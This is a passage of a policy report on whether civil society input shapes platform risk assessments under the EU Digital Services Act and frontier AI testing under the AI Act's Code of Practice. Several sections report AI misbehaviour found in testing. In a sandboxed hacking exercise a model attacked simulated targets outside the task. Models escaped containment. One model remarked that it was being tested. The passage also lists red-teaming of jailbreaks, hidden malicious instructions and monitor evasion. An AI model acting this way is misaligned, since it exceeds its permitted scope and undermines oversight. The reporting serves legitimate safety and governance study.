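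It is hard to trace civil society's contributions any further. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from a Berlin research institute, examined how the Board used its sources. The Board listed the companies' documents in detail, but it gave only a brief overview of some civil society and academic sources and said it had relied on the best available information. Apart from some citations of company reports, it did not link claims to specific sources. For example, the Board added crises and disasters to the risks to public debate because "providers and CSOs" (civil society organisations) had reported them, but it did not say which providers or organisations. A charity that had sent evidence about disasters therefore could not show that its submission had led to the addition.

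The Board also listed measures that companies use alongside measures that civil society had suggested, without assessing which ones work, and said that nothing in the report evaluated compliance with the Act. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy argue that the Board arranged the contributions in a way that favoured the companies' explanation, in which bad actors cause most harm and a platform's design is largely neutral. Scott gives more prominence to the passages on recommender systems. Scott and the two organisations agree that the report includes the concern about design, but differ on how much attention the Board gave it.

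Enforcement could have more effect, and outsiders sometimes produce evidence that a regulator can check by repeating their tests. In one study described by the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate simulated a 13-year-old girl in Ireland watching a YouTube video about eating disorders for the first time. About a third of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating disorder content. YouTube had cited crisis resource panels as a safeguard, but the researchers found them in only two of the 27 EU countries.

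ECNL says that the Commission's investigations, including one into TikTok, have exposed gaps in risk assessments similar to the gaps that civil society had criticised. This is encouraging for the critics, but it doesn't show that they influenced the Commission, which can demand internal documents and could have reached the same conclusion by itself.

Official guidelines are a better documented route from consultation to risk assessments. The Commission must consult the public on them, and Snapchat expanded its assessment after the guidelines on minors were issued. Showing that civil society had influence would also require evidence that a particular submission changed the guidelines.

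On present evidence, going through regulators probably works better, mainly because companies respond to them. TikTok reacted within days when the Commission opened its case on TikTok Lite, while the forum's participants were still asking for answers after several years. But this comparison shows the power of regulators, and only indirectly the influence of the groups that write to them. Going through regulators also favours organisations that can do technical research. ECNL notes that few civil society organisations have the expertise to analyse platforms' non-public data, and that platforms often make the data hard to obtain or refuse access outright.

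*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* makes a more hopeful case for combining the two routes. It argues that the Commission should maintain a procedure, called a "virtuous loop", through which civil society specifies and refines standards for online speech over time. On this view, the Commission should not set detailed standards itself, because freedom of expression binds it directly. The loop works only if companies or regulators respond to criticism. In the reports of late 2025, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy saw little sign that the companies were learning from one round to the next.

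### Legitimacy without influence

Even if consultation rarely changes anything, it may still benefit the company that holds it. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look responsible. It also points out that participation is work, and that a company can extract people's labour and knowledge without giving them any power. Arnstein objected to hollow participation, and the paper applies her objection to machine learning.

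Platform consultation gives the criticism some support. A company that attends the forum can cite its attendance in a risk report as a sign of diligence, whether or not it acts on what it hears. Charities give up staff time and may lose trust. According to the Global Network Initiative, some face a backlash from their own constituents for dealing with companies the constituents believe are acting in bad faith. Poorly planned consultation can also expose civil society groups to political risks, which are serious for those working under repressive governments.

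Defenders of consultation can reply that staying away would leave companies with even less outside knowledge. Regular contact also builds relationships that a human rights group may need in a crisis, when it might have to reach a platform within hours. And some influence leaves no record, as when an engineer remembers a conversation months later and designs a feature differently. These arguments are plausible, and Sloane and colleagues object only to exploitative participation. But unrecorded influence could be used to defend almost any consultation, including the show of hands in New Haven.

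Better records could settle part of this disagreement. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group suggests that platforms publish feedback logs or summaries of their consultations. A useful log would list each main recommendation, the company's answer and any change to the assessment, with names removed where participants could be in danger. A company might fill the log with trivial suggestions it had accepted, so participants would need to check that it included their main requests. They could then use it to decide whether to take part again. Forum participants in 2026 considered it legitimate to refuse, to engage only on some issues or to work through a trusted intermediary.

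## What do the rules for general-purpose AI say about consulting outsiders?

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to consult the people a general-purpose model may harm before releasing it. The Code of Practice goes somewhat further. It lists community consultation as one way to gather information about a risk, and developers that sign it commit to using the information they gather when they design tests. But a developer makes several choices between hearing a community's concern and running a test, and it can lawfully drop the concern at almost any of them.

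### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act's strictest duties cover only models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission.

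Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties mentions affected groups or civil society. Article 56 allows civil society organisations to support the drafting of codes of practice, which include rules for testing.

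The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into detailed steps. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed any part of the Code by the end of July 2026. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but they can show compliance in other ways.

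The Code normally requires signatories to have an external evaluator test the model, but it leaves consultation optional. Article 55 of the Act mentions neither, so the Commission's statement that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act does not explain the difference. The drafters could have treated consultation the same way as external evaluation, at least for risks that fall on particular groups.

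### Four compulsory risks and a wider list

Signatories don't have to test for every kind of harm. They must always assess the four "specified systemic risks" listed in Appendix 1.4 of the chapter, and they look for others in the much wider range described in Appendix 1.1.

| | The four specified risks (Appendix 1.4) | Other risks (Appendix 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Anything else within five types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
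| When the developer must assess them | Always | Only if it decides that the risk is systemic |
| How it decides whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on what the model can do | The same tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

Signatories must draw on the examples in the wider list when they look for risks. These include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. The developer then considers whether each possible risk has the three essential characteristics from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

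The first characteristic is the hardest to show for many everyday harms. Suppose a disability organisation finds that a model writes less enthusiastic job references for disabled people. The developer can answer that older and smaller models do the same, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The organisation could point out that the chapter lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and that millions of people use the model. But wide use is evidence of the risk's size, and does little to show that only an advanced model could cause it.

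The rules protect fundamental rights less than the Commission's announcements suggest. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside nuclear incidents and loss of control. Under the Code, a signatory must consider fundamental rights but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them. The compulsory list mentions them only as something that harmful manipulation could undermine. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights every year.

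A short compulsory list is defensible. A developer with a few weeks for testing may do four assessments better than twenty, and discrimination often depends on the product another company builds with the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk products, such as hiring tools, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or later, so for now they can't make up for what a developer leaves out of its assessments.

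The division also affects who can contribute. Disability organisations and youth charities know most about risks that a signatory may set aside, and usually know much less about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which it must assess. Manipulation is the exception among the risks it must assess, because people who have been deceived or pressured can describe how it happened.

### How the drafters arrived at these lists

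Civil society groups had fought over this division while the experts drafted the Code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included developers, other businesses, academics and civil society. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Thirteen independent experts led the work through three rounds of consultation.

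Participants met in working groups, where they could speak, question the chairs and answer polls. They could also comment in writing. According to the European Commission, the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) how it contributed to the Safety and Security chapter through several of these consultations.

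From the start, the European Commission planned to invite developers to separate workshops with the chairs in every round, with minutes for the other participants, because the Code was mainly addressed to developers. When the third draft appeared, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the Commission. Developers know best which tests are feasible, which is a good reason to hear from them in detail, but they also had the most to gain from lighter commitments.

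The second draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks developers had to consider. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters removed it from that list and let developers choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights. Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that protecting fundamental rights had become optional. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also complained.

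In the final version, signatories must look for risks of all five types, including risks to fundamental rights, and describe to the AI Office how they did so. The drafters did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list. Civil society thus got a rule that signatories must look for these risks, but they don't have to test for them.

This is closer to traceable influence than anything reviewers found in the platforms' reports, mainly because the Commission published dated drafts that anyone can compare. Participants in the platforms' annual forum, by contrast, at first had to advise on assessments they hadn't seen. Civil society wasn't solely responsible for the change, since the politicians wanted much the same thing. The change was also to a rule for developers, so it has influenced a test only if some developer has since found and tested for a risk it would otherwise have ignored.

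### Following one concern through the Code

Suppose a youth charity has heard from dozens of teenagers like those in the earlier example, who confide about self-harm only in a chatbot. The charity wants a developer that has signed the Code to test whether the developer's next model keeps such teenagers from turning to other people.

The Code's opening recitals are encouraging, though they are statements of principle and the commitments come later. In Recital (a), signatories recognise that they should take account of relevant actors throughout a model's life, including "stakeholders likely to be affected by the model". In Recital (e), they recognise that engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society" is important for understanding a model's effects. The word "lay" means the charity could send a youth worker or a former user of its helpline rather than a psychiatrist.

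Measure 3.1 commits signatories to gathering information that doesn't depend on a particular model. It gives eight examples of methods, starting with web searches and literature reviews. The seventh is expert interviews or panels, and the eighth is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which can be used to study effects on people, including vulnerable groups.

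A developer can drop the concern at this step, because the measure introduces all eight methods with "such as" and joins the last two with "and/or". The developer could search the web and read some journal articles without ever speaking to a teenager. The charity might reply that the search must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and that the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Published research on teenagers and chatbots may describe outdated models, so reading alone might not be suitable. The AI Office could accept this argument, especially since, under Recital (i), the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The argument would be a good one in a dispute, but it doesn't entitle the charity to a meeting.

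Suppose a developer consults a charity about chatbots that keep lonely teenagers talking. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, what the developer learns feeds into its list of possible risks, and the examples it must draw on include public mental health. The developer may still decide that the risk is not systemic, because less advanced chatbots also keep lonely teenagers talking. If it can justify that view, the Code does not commit it to testing for the problem.

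The charity could try to present its concern as harmful manipulation, which the developer must assess, but a chatbot that is merely too agreeable probably falls outside the definition, even if the effect on a teenager is serious. The definition mentions long exchanges and people who can't reasonably detect the influence, but it concerns the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

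**Designing the test.** If the developer accepts the risk, the firmest requirement in the process applies to what the charity reported. Under Measure 3.2, the information gathered earlier "will" inform the design of the evaluations. A developer that has heard how the trouble builds up over a month would find it hard to justify testing only single messages. Tests must also be a good guide to how the model behaves in real use, and one way to show this is to document how the test conditions differ.

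Even so, the word "inform" leaves the judgement to the test designer, who might simulate a conversation of 20 messages and decide that this is close enough to a month of conversation. A developer that consulted no one can also comply by using a literature review to inform the design. The developer must describe its tests to the AI Office but doesn't have to say where each part of a test came from, so even a charity that had changed a test might be unable to prove it.

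**Deciding on release.** The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not require it to ask anyone else how much risk to teenagers is tolerable. However, Measure 1.1 requires the developer to describe, in its standing framework for managing systemic risks, whether input from external actors influences decisions to proceed with a model and, if so, by what process. Measure 7.2 requires its report on each model to state whether such input informed the decision.

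A developer can answer "no" to both questions and still comply. The report must cover "whether and how" input from specialist external evaluators informed the decision, but only "whether" input from other outsiders did. A developer could therefore report that outside input informed its decision without naming the charity that gave it, describing the advice or explaining why the developer rejected most of it.

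The charity might never see the answer anyway. The developer may not publish a summary of the report, and if it does, the summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not mention consultation. The AI Office is better placed to see the answer. It may let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send the Office its reasons for proceeding, including the statement on outside input, without delay.

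### After release

The Code gives affected people more ways to contribute once the model is on the market. Measure 3.5 lists 11 example methods of monitoring, including "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders", community-driven evaluations, anonymous reporting channels and support for research with civil society. Signatories must take these examples into account but can choose among them. This wording is slightly stronger than the wording for methods of gathering information before release.

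The firm duties begin when somebody is seriously hurt. A signatory with good reason to suspect that its model led to serious harm to a person's mental or physical health must report this to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if the person died. The report must identify the harm and the victim or affected group. So although the charity's warning before the release triggered no deadline, it could trigger one by telling the developer that a teenager is in hospital.

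Some of this order is unavoidable, because people can't report their experience of a model they haven't used. But teenagers have used earlier chatbots, and Measure 2.1 requires developers to consider incidents and monitoring from their own and similar models when they list the risks of a new one. The charity may therefore do better to document failures in today's models than to ask to take part in testing the next one, because a developer can refuse that request but has committed to considering relevant evidence about existing models.

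### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the rules for these models applied without penalties. The AI Office held technical discussions with developers about how they assessed risk, according to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 101, a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, covers how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

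The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups, one on safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. Neither group's description mentions consulting affected people.

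In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. It asked how often this had happened, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. These were sensible priorities after a year in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, but they make it less likely that the AI Office will soon examine whether a developer should have interviewed affected groups such as teenagers.

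Signatories must keep a record of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments and produce it on request. The AI Office could therefore easily ask why a developer chose a web search over a community consultation, and a few such questions might change developers' habits without any fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society organisations and others warning that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. Claims about consultation are easier to check than most such declarations, because the AI Office could contact the organisations a developer says it consulted.

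Members of the public can also use a complaint tool to report alleged breaches of the Act, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a Commission announcement republished by 1848. A charity would have trouble using the tool to complain that nobody had consulted it, because it would have to explain which rule the developer had broken. It would do better to argue that the developer had missed a serious risk, and to offer its own evidence.

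### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The AI Act also created two bodies of outsiders to advise the regulators. One of these, the advisory forum, is the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how the Act is applied, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications. Only 36 of them, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. The share that represents the public could be even smaller, since trade associations are often non-profits too. One of ECNL's staff is a member of the forum, so ECNL has an interest in it.

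The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later ECNL (2026) and other organisations wrote to the head of the AI Office to complain that they still had no results. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. ECNL says the forum had by then missed the chance to advise on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems and on the changes that postponed some of the Act's rules.

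The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at that meeting, on 16 November. One co-chair represents commercial members, and the other, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, represents the rest. Members also discussed two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice, AI agents and AI companions, and AI companions are very close to the youth charity's concern.

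According to the European Commission, the forum gives opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not test models or decide on releases. The scientific panel has more direct power. Its 60 independent experts serve in a personal capacity and focus on general-purpose AI. If the panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model and appoint panel members to help, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

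The panel has already affected enforcement by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its planned work includes harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", which arise from how people and technology interact, so it may take up subjects on which charities have evidence. But its members serve as experts, and none represents an affected group. The forum includes organisations that speak for such groups, but it can't trigger a test.

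The charity could still do better by going through the two bodies together than by approaching the developer directly. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends them or publishes. If the forum advised on AI companions and the AI Office passed on the charity's findings, every signatory preparing a model with systemic risk would have to consider them. Each could still decide that the risk was not systemic, but it would have to tell the AI Office how it had looked for systemic risks.

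### Other rules

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives affected people no right to be heard before a release. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if it arises from certain causes, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The charity's concern would fall outside this definition. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but they would normally do so after something has gone wrong.

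The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA gives affected people a much larger part, with stakeholder engagement as one of its main components. Assessors identify who may be affected, decide how to involve them, and use what they learn to check their assumptions about harms and remedies. The method works best for a system with a known purpose, because assessors can then work out whom to ask.

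HUDERIA, however, is guidance that no developer has to use. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which HUDERIA supports, binds the states that ratify it. Article 16 requires their measures for managing AI risks to consider the views of people whose rights may be affected, but only "where appropriate". The same qualification weakens Recital 90 of the Digital Services Act.

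## Whom do AI developers involve before a release?

The outsiders who test advanced models before release are mostly government institutes, security firms and small specialist evaluators. Some of the evaluators are non-profits, but developers invite them for their knowledge of biology or cyberattacks, and they don't represent anybody. Developers do consult child-safety organisations, doctors and sometimes the general public, but usually about how a model should behave or about a model already in use.

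### What the system cards show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The rows below on Google and xAI cover older models and come from the Future of Life Institute, which compared eight developers in November 2025, partly by surveying them.

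| Model | Outsiders | Risk | Stage and access | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute (government) | Attacks outside the assigned task; ability to evade monitoring | Before release, in limited time | No change reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, three days | No change reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio (non-profit) | Biological weapons | Several pre-release versions, some without safeguards | No change reported |
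| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyberattacks | Before release | Part of the evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Version with safeguards | No change reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | Ways around the safeguards ("jailbreaks") | Special access showing which safeguard blocked an attempt | Found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
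| GPT-6 Astra | 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists | Biological risks of future models | Two-day workshop | Clearer threat models, longer list of possible safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR (non-profit) and other evaluators | Automated AI research and other risks | Different versions of the model | Contributed to risk ratings and the launch decision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations, some from civil society | Autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons, societal risk | More than three weeks for at least one evaluator | Google's staff rated the severity of the findings |
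| Grok 4 | Unnamed evaluators | Not stated | More than five weeks for at least one evaluator | None stated |

OpenAI names no advocacy organisation or affected group among Astra's testers, and Anthropic mentions neither in its general description of external testing. The Future of Life Institute recorded civil society testers for only one of the eight developers, Google. Google didn't name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether they spoke for anyone at risk.

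The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the safety material for Gemini 3 on his blog, thezvi, complained that Google still had not named its external testers. He argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts in Google's account, even if their own reports took longer. The AI Agent Index found a similar gap for the Gemini app, which Google says "external raters" help to red-team.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta may have improved since. According to Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, recent documents, including Meta's for its newer model Muse Spark, are much more explicit about external evaluations than the reporting on GPT-4 was.

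The cards give the least information about what the outsiders changed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs with a clearer ban. OpenAI published these figures but reported no changes made because of them. It added monitoring for misbehaviour by the released model, but credited this to its experience of using Astra internally. The institute may also have influenced that decision, but readers can't tell from the card.

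Anthropic comes closer to providing the information about external evaluators that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. It says their input contributes to its risk ratings and launch decisions, but it doesn't describe a decision that their input changed. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's own assessment, so in that case there may have been no change to describe.

Outside testers also have little control over what the public reads. In 2025 OpenAI had the final say on which parts of evaluators' reports went into its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has nevertheless published some unflattering caveats, including Apollo Research's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had three days to test the model, with access to its reasoning for only two of them, and found that Astra often mentioned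 in its reasoning that it was being tested.

### How OpenAI tested biology and teenagers' safety

OpenAI tested Astra for both biological risk and harm to teenagers, and outside knowledge entered these two sets of tests very differently.

In biology, outsiders contributed at almost every step. Virologists wrote and reviewed 322 laboratory questions for a SecureBio test that OpenAI used. Other scientists wrote up procedures from their own laboratories and added errors for the model to find. Twelve experts with doctorates took this error-finding test so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. Companies and academics supplied unpublished experimental results, which the model could not have memorised.

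OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts to help set provisional danger thresholds for three new biology tests. The company made the final decision, and the experts' individual answers are not public, so this was consultation in Arnstein's sense. Outsiders are absent more often from setting acceptance criteria like these than from any other part of an evaluation.

OpenAI tested six areas for teenagers, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also ran long simulated conversations about mental health, in which a program played the user and responded to Astra's replies. OpenAI counted a harmful reply at any point in these conversations, whereas in its standard tests it checks only the last reply. These tests cover much of what the youth charity in the earlier example wanted.

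OpenAI names no outside contributor to either set of tests. It built many of the cases from difficult conversations with real users, so teenagers may have contributed to the tests without knowing it. To measure factual errors before a release, OpenAI also reruns conversations in which adult users reported a mistake. Those users have no say in how OpenAI interprets their reports.

Records such as complaints and conversation logs can reveal missed harms, but not all of them. A teenager who stops using ChatGPT after a bad reply, or who doesn't recognise the reply as harmful, may never complain. A conversation log also can't show what happened after the teenager closed the app.

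Developers could also use more help from ordinary people in evaluating manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) both cover this risk. When Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

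### Child-safety specialists and clinicians

Developers have worked with organisations closer to the people at risk, but much of the evidence is outside the system cards. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it had used feedback from specialists at Thorn, an American non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, to update its classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) and fine-tune its models. Most testers of Astra can't point to a reported product change like this. But the announcement mentions Thorn in only one sentence, so readers can't tell what Thorn criticised or whether it saw the model before the public did.

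Anthropic explained the general method that month in *Challenges in Red Teaming AI Systems*. Outside specialists test the model in depth against one of Anthropic's policies on misuse. Thorn worked on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. All three are civil society organisations, and each contributed knowledge that engineers are unlikely to have. For example, a researcher who follows extremist groups knows which innocent-looking phrases their members currently use.

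Clinicians have had a more lasting effect on tests. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. It recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to write the criteria for grading answers to each conversation. One criterion might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and another subtract points for an unsafe dose. A program then uses the criteria to grade any new model's answers.

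The physicians therefore didn't need to see Astra to influence its evaluation. OpenAI ran HealthBench on it more than a year after they had finished their work on the benchmark. A written test is easy to reuse and requires no confidential access, but it goes out of date. OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is nearly unable to distinguish between the best models, and recommends a newer version built around clinicians' own use of AI. That version may be harder for models, but it focuses less on patients.

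OpenAI also involved clinicians in changing a model's behaviour. *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5, which was already in use. The experts wrote ideal replies, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from newer and older models. By their ratings, the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI both paid for the work and reported the result. It had also chosen difficult cases, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday conversations.

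The clinicians agreed with one another about the replies only 71% to 77% of the time. When they disagree, a developer has to decide whose judgement to follow. People who have lived through a suicidal crisis might settle some of these disagreements differently from their doctors.

Anthropic reported in *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (2025) that it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicide and self-harm. Few developers have reported coming closer to involving the affected group in the running example. The group's task was to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, which is different from helping to test whether it handles them that way.

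### Input on behaviour and input on tests

A young person can advise a developer on how a chatbot should behave or how it should be tested. She might say that it should encourage lonely users to contact a friend, or that testers should simulate a month of conversations because nobody confides on the first night. A developer can accept the first suggestion and still miss the harm by testing badly.

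Anthropic sought public input on model behaviour in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and correct its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

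The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support and rewrote them as training principles. This public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to disabled people. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and that the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability status.

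The public's influence can be traced here because the only intended difference between the models was the text the public had helped write. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models, and credited the experiment. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested.

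The participants in Anthropic's experiment, however, didn't choose the tests or set a score that a model had to reach before release. The researchers measured bias with an existing set of multiple-choice questions and didn't ask the public whether those questions described the discrimination people had faced. The sample was meant to reflect American adults, so people with disabilities made up only a small part of it. They benefited because enough other participants agreed with them, and a less popular group could not count on that support.

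Public input on how a model should behave could inform its tests. If participants agree that a model should be accessible to disabled people, a developer can ask disabled users to write tasks that test this. OpenAI already derives its teenage safety tests from principles in the Model Spec. People who influence those principles may indirectly affect the tests, but they depend on the company's staff to turn a principle into a fair measurement.

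### Public red-teaming exercises

Ordinary people have tested models most directly at public red-teaming events. The best known was at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. According to the organisers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge: Transparency Report* (2024), 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with language models from eight companies. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to state false information about a person or reveal a hidden credit card number. The screen didn't show which company had made the model.

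The participants were a broader group than a hacker convention normally attracts. The organisers brought in community college students, and Black Tech Street, a civil society organisation from Tulsa, brought Black residents to look for racial bias among other faults. In about 15% of the conversations, participants got a model to break its rules. Many successful attempts looked much like ordinary use, which suggests that people can run into these faults without trying.

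The companies supplied models they had already released, so the event couldn't influence the original releases. It was a poor way to estimate how common faults were, because participants chose their own challenges and had a competitive reason to pick easy ones. But it showed that people without training could find real faults in under an hour.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, designed a more focused exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped run the DEF CON event. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries took part, most of them online. The agency chose the in-person participants partly for their knowledge of language and culture. They used everyday requests, in English and their own languages, to test four models for stereotypes. More of the successful attempts to elicit stereotypes were in regional languages than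 in English, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed much of the problem. As at DEF CON, the models were already available.

The US standards agency NIST tried to connect such exercises to real use through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in 2024. ARIA combines ordinary model tests with red teaming and "field testing", in which people use an application as they normally would. In one pilot scenario, a chatbot was supposed to discuss television programmes without giving away their plots. The pilot tested small applications submitted by teams, so it helped NIST develop a method but had no bearing on the release of a general-purpose model.

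In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, on systems that included Meta's Llama. Participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025). NIST never published its report on the exercise. Companies whose systems were tested may have learned from the exercise, but others could not.

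None of these events tested a major unreleased model, but developers have given fairly large groups access before a release. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions in four phases from early March to late June. Ten of them started with versions still early in development, and in the last phase the testers used the model as it would appear on an iPhone.

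OpenAI selected these people as individual testers, and a person from Kenya does not represent Kenyans simply by taking part. But the exercise shows that people outside a handful of specialist organisations can see a model before its release. It lasted almost four months, compared with SecureBio's four business days on Astra.

### Why developers prefer selected experts

Developers have practical reasons for returning to the same few testers. OpenAI says long relationships let its red-teaming partners learn its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks from one model to the next. OpenAI also tells trusted testers more than it tells ordinary users, including which of its safeguards blocked an attempt. This information helps testers find weaknesses faster, but it would also help an attacker.

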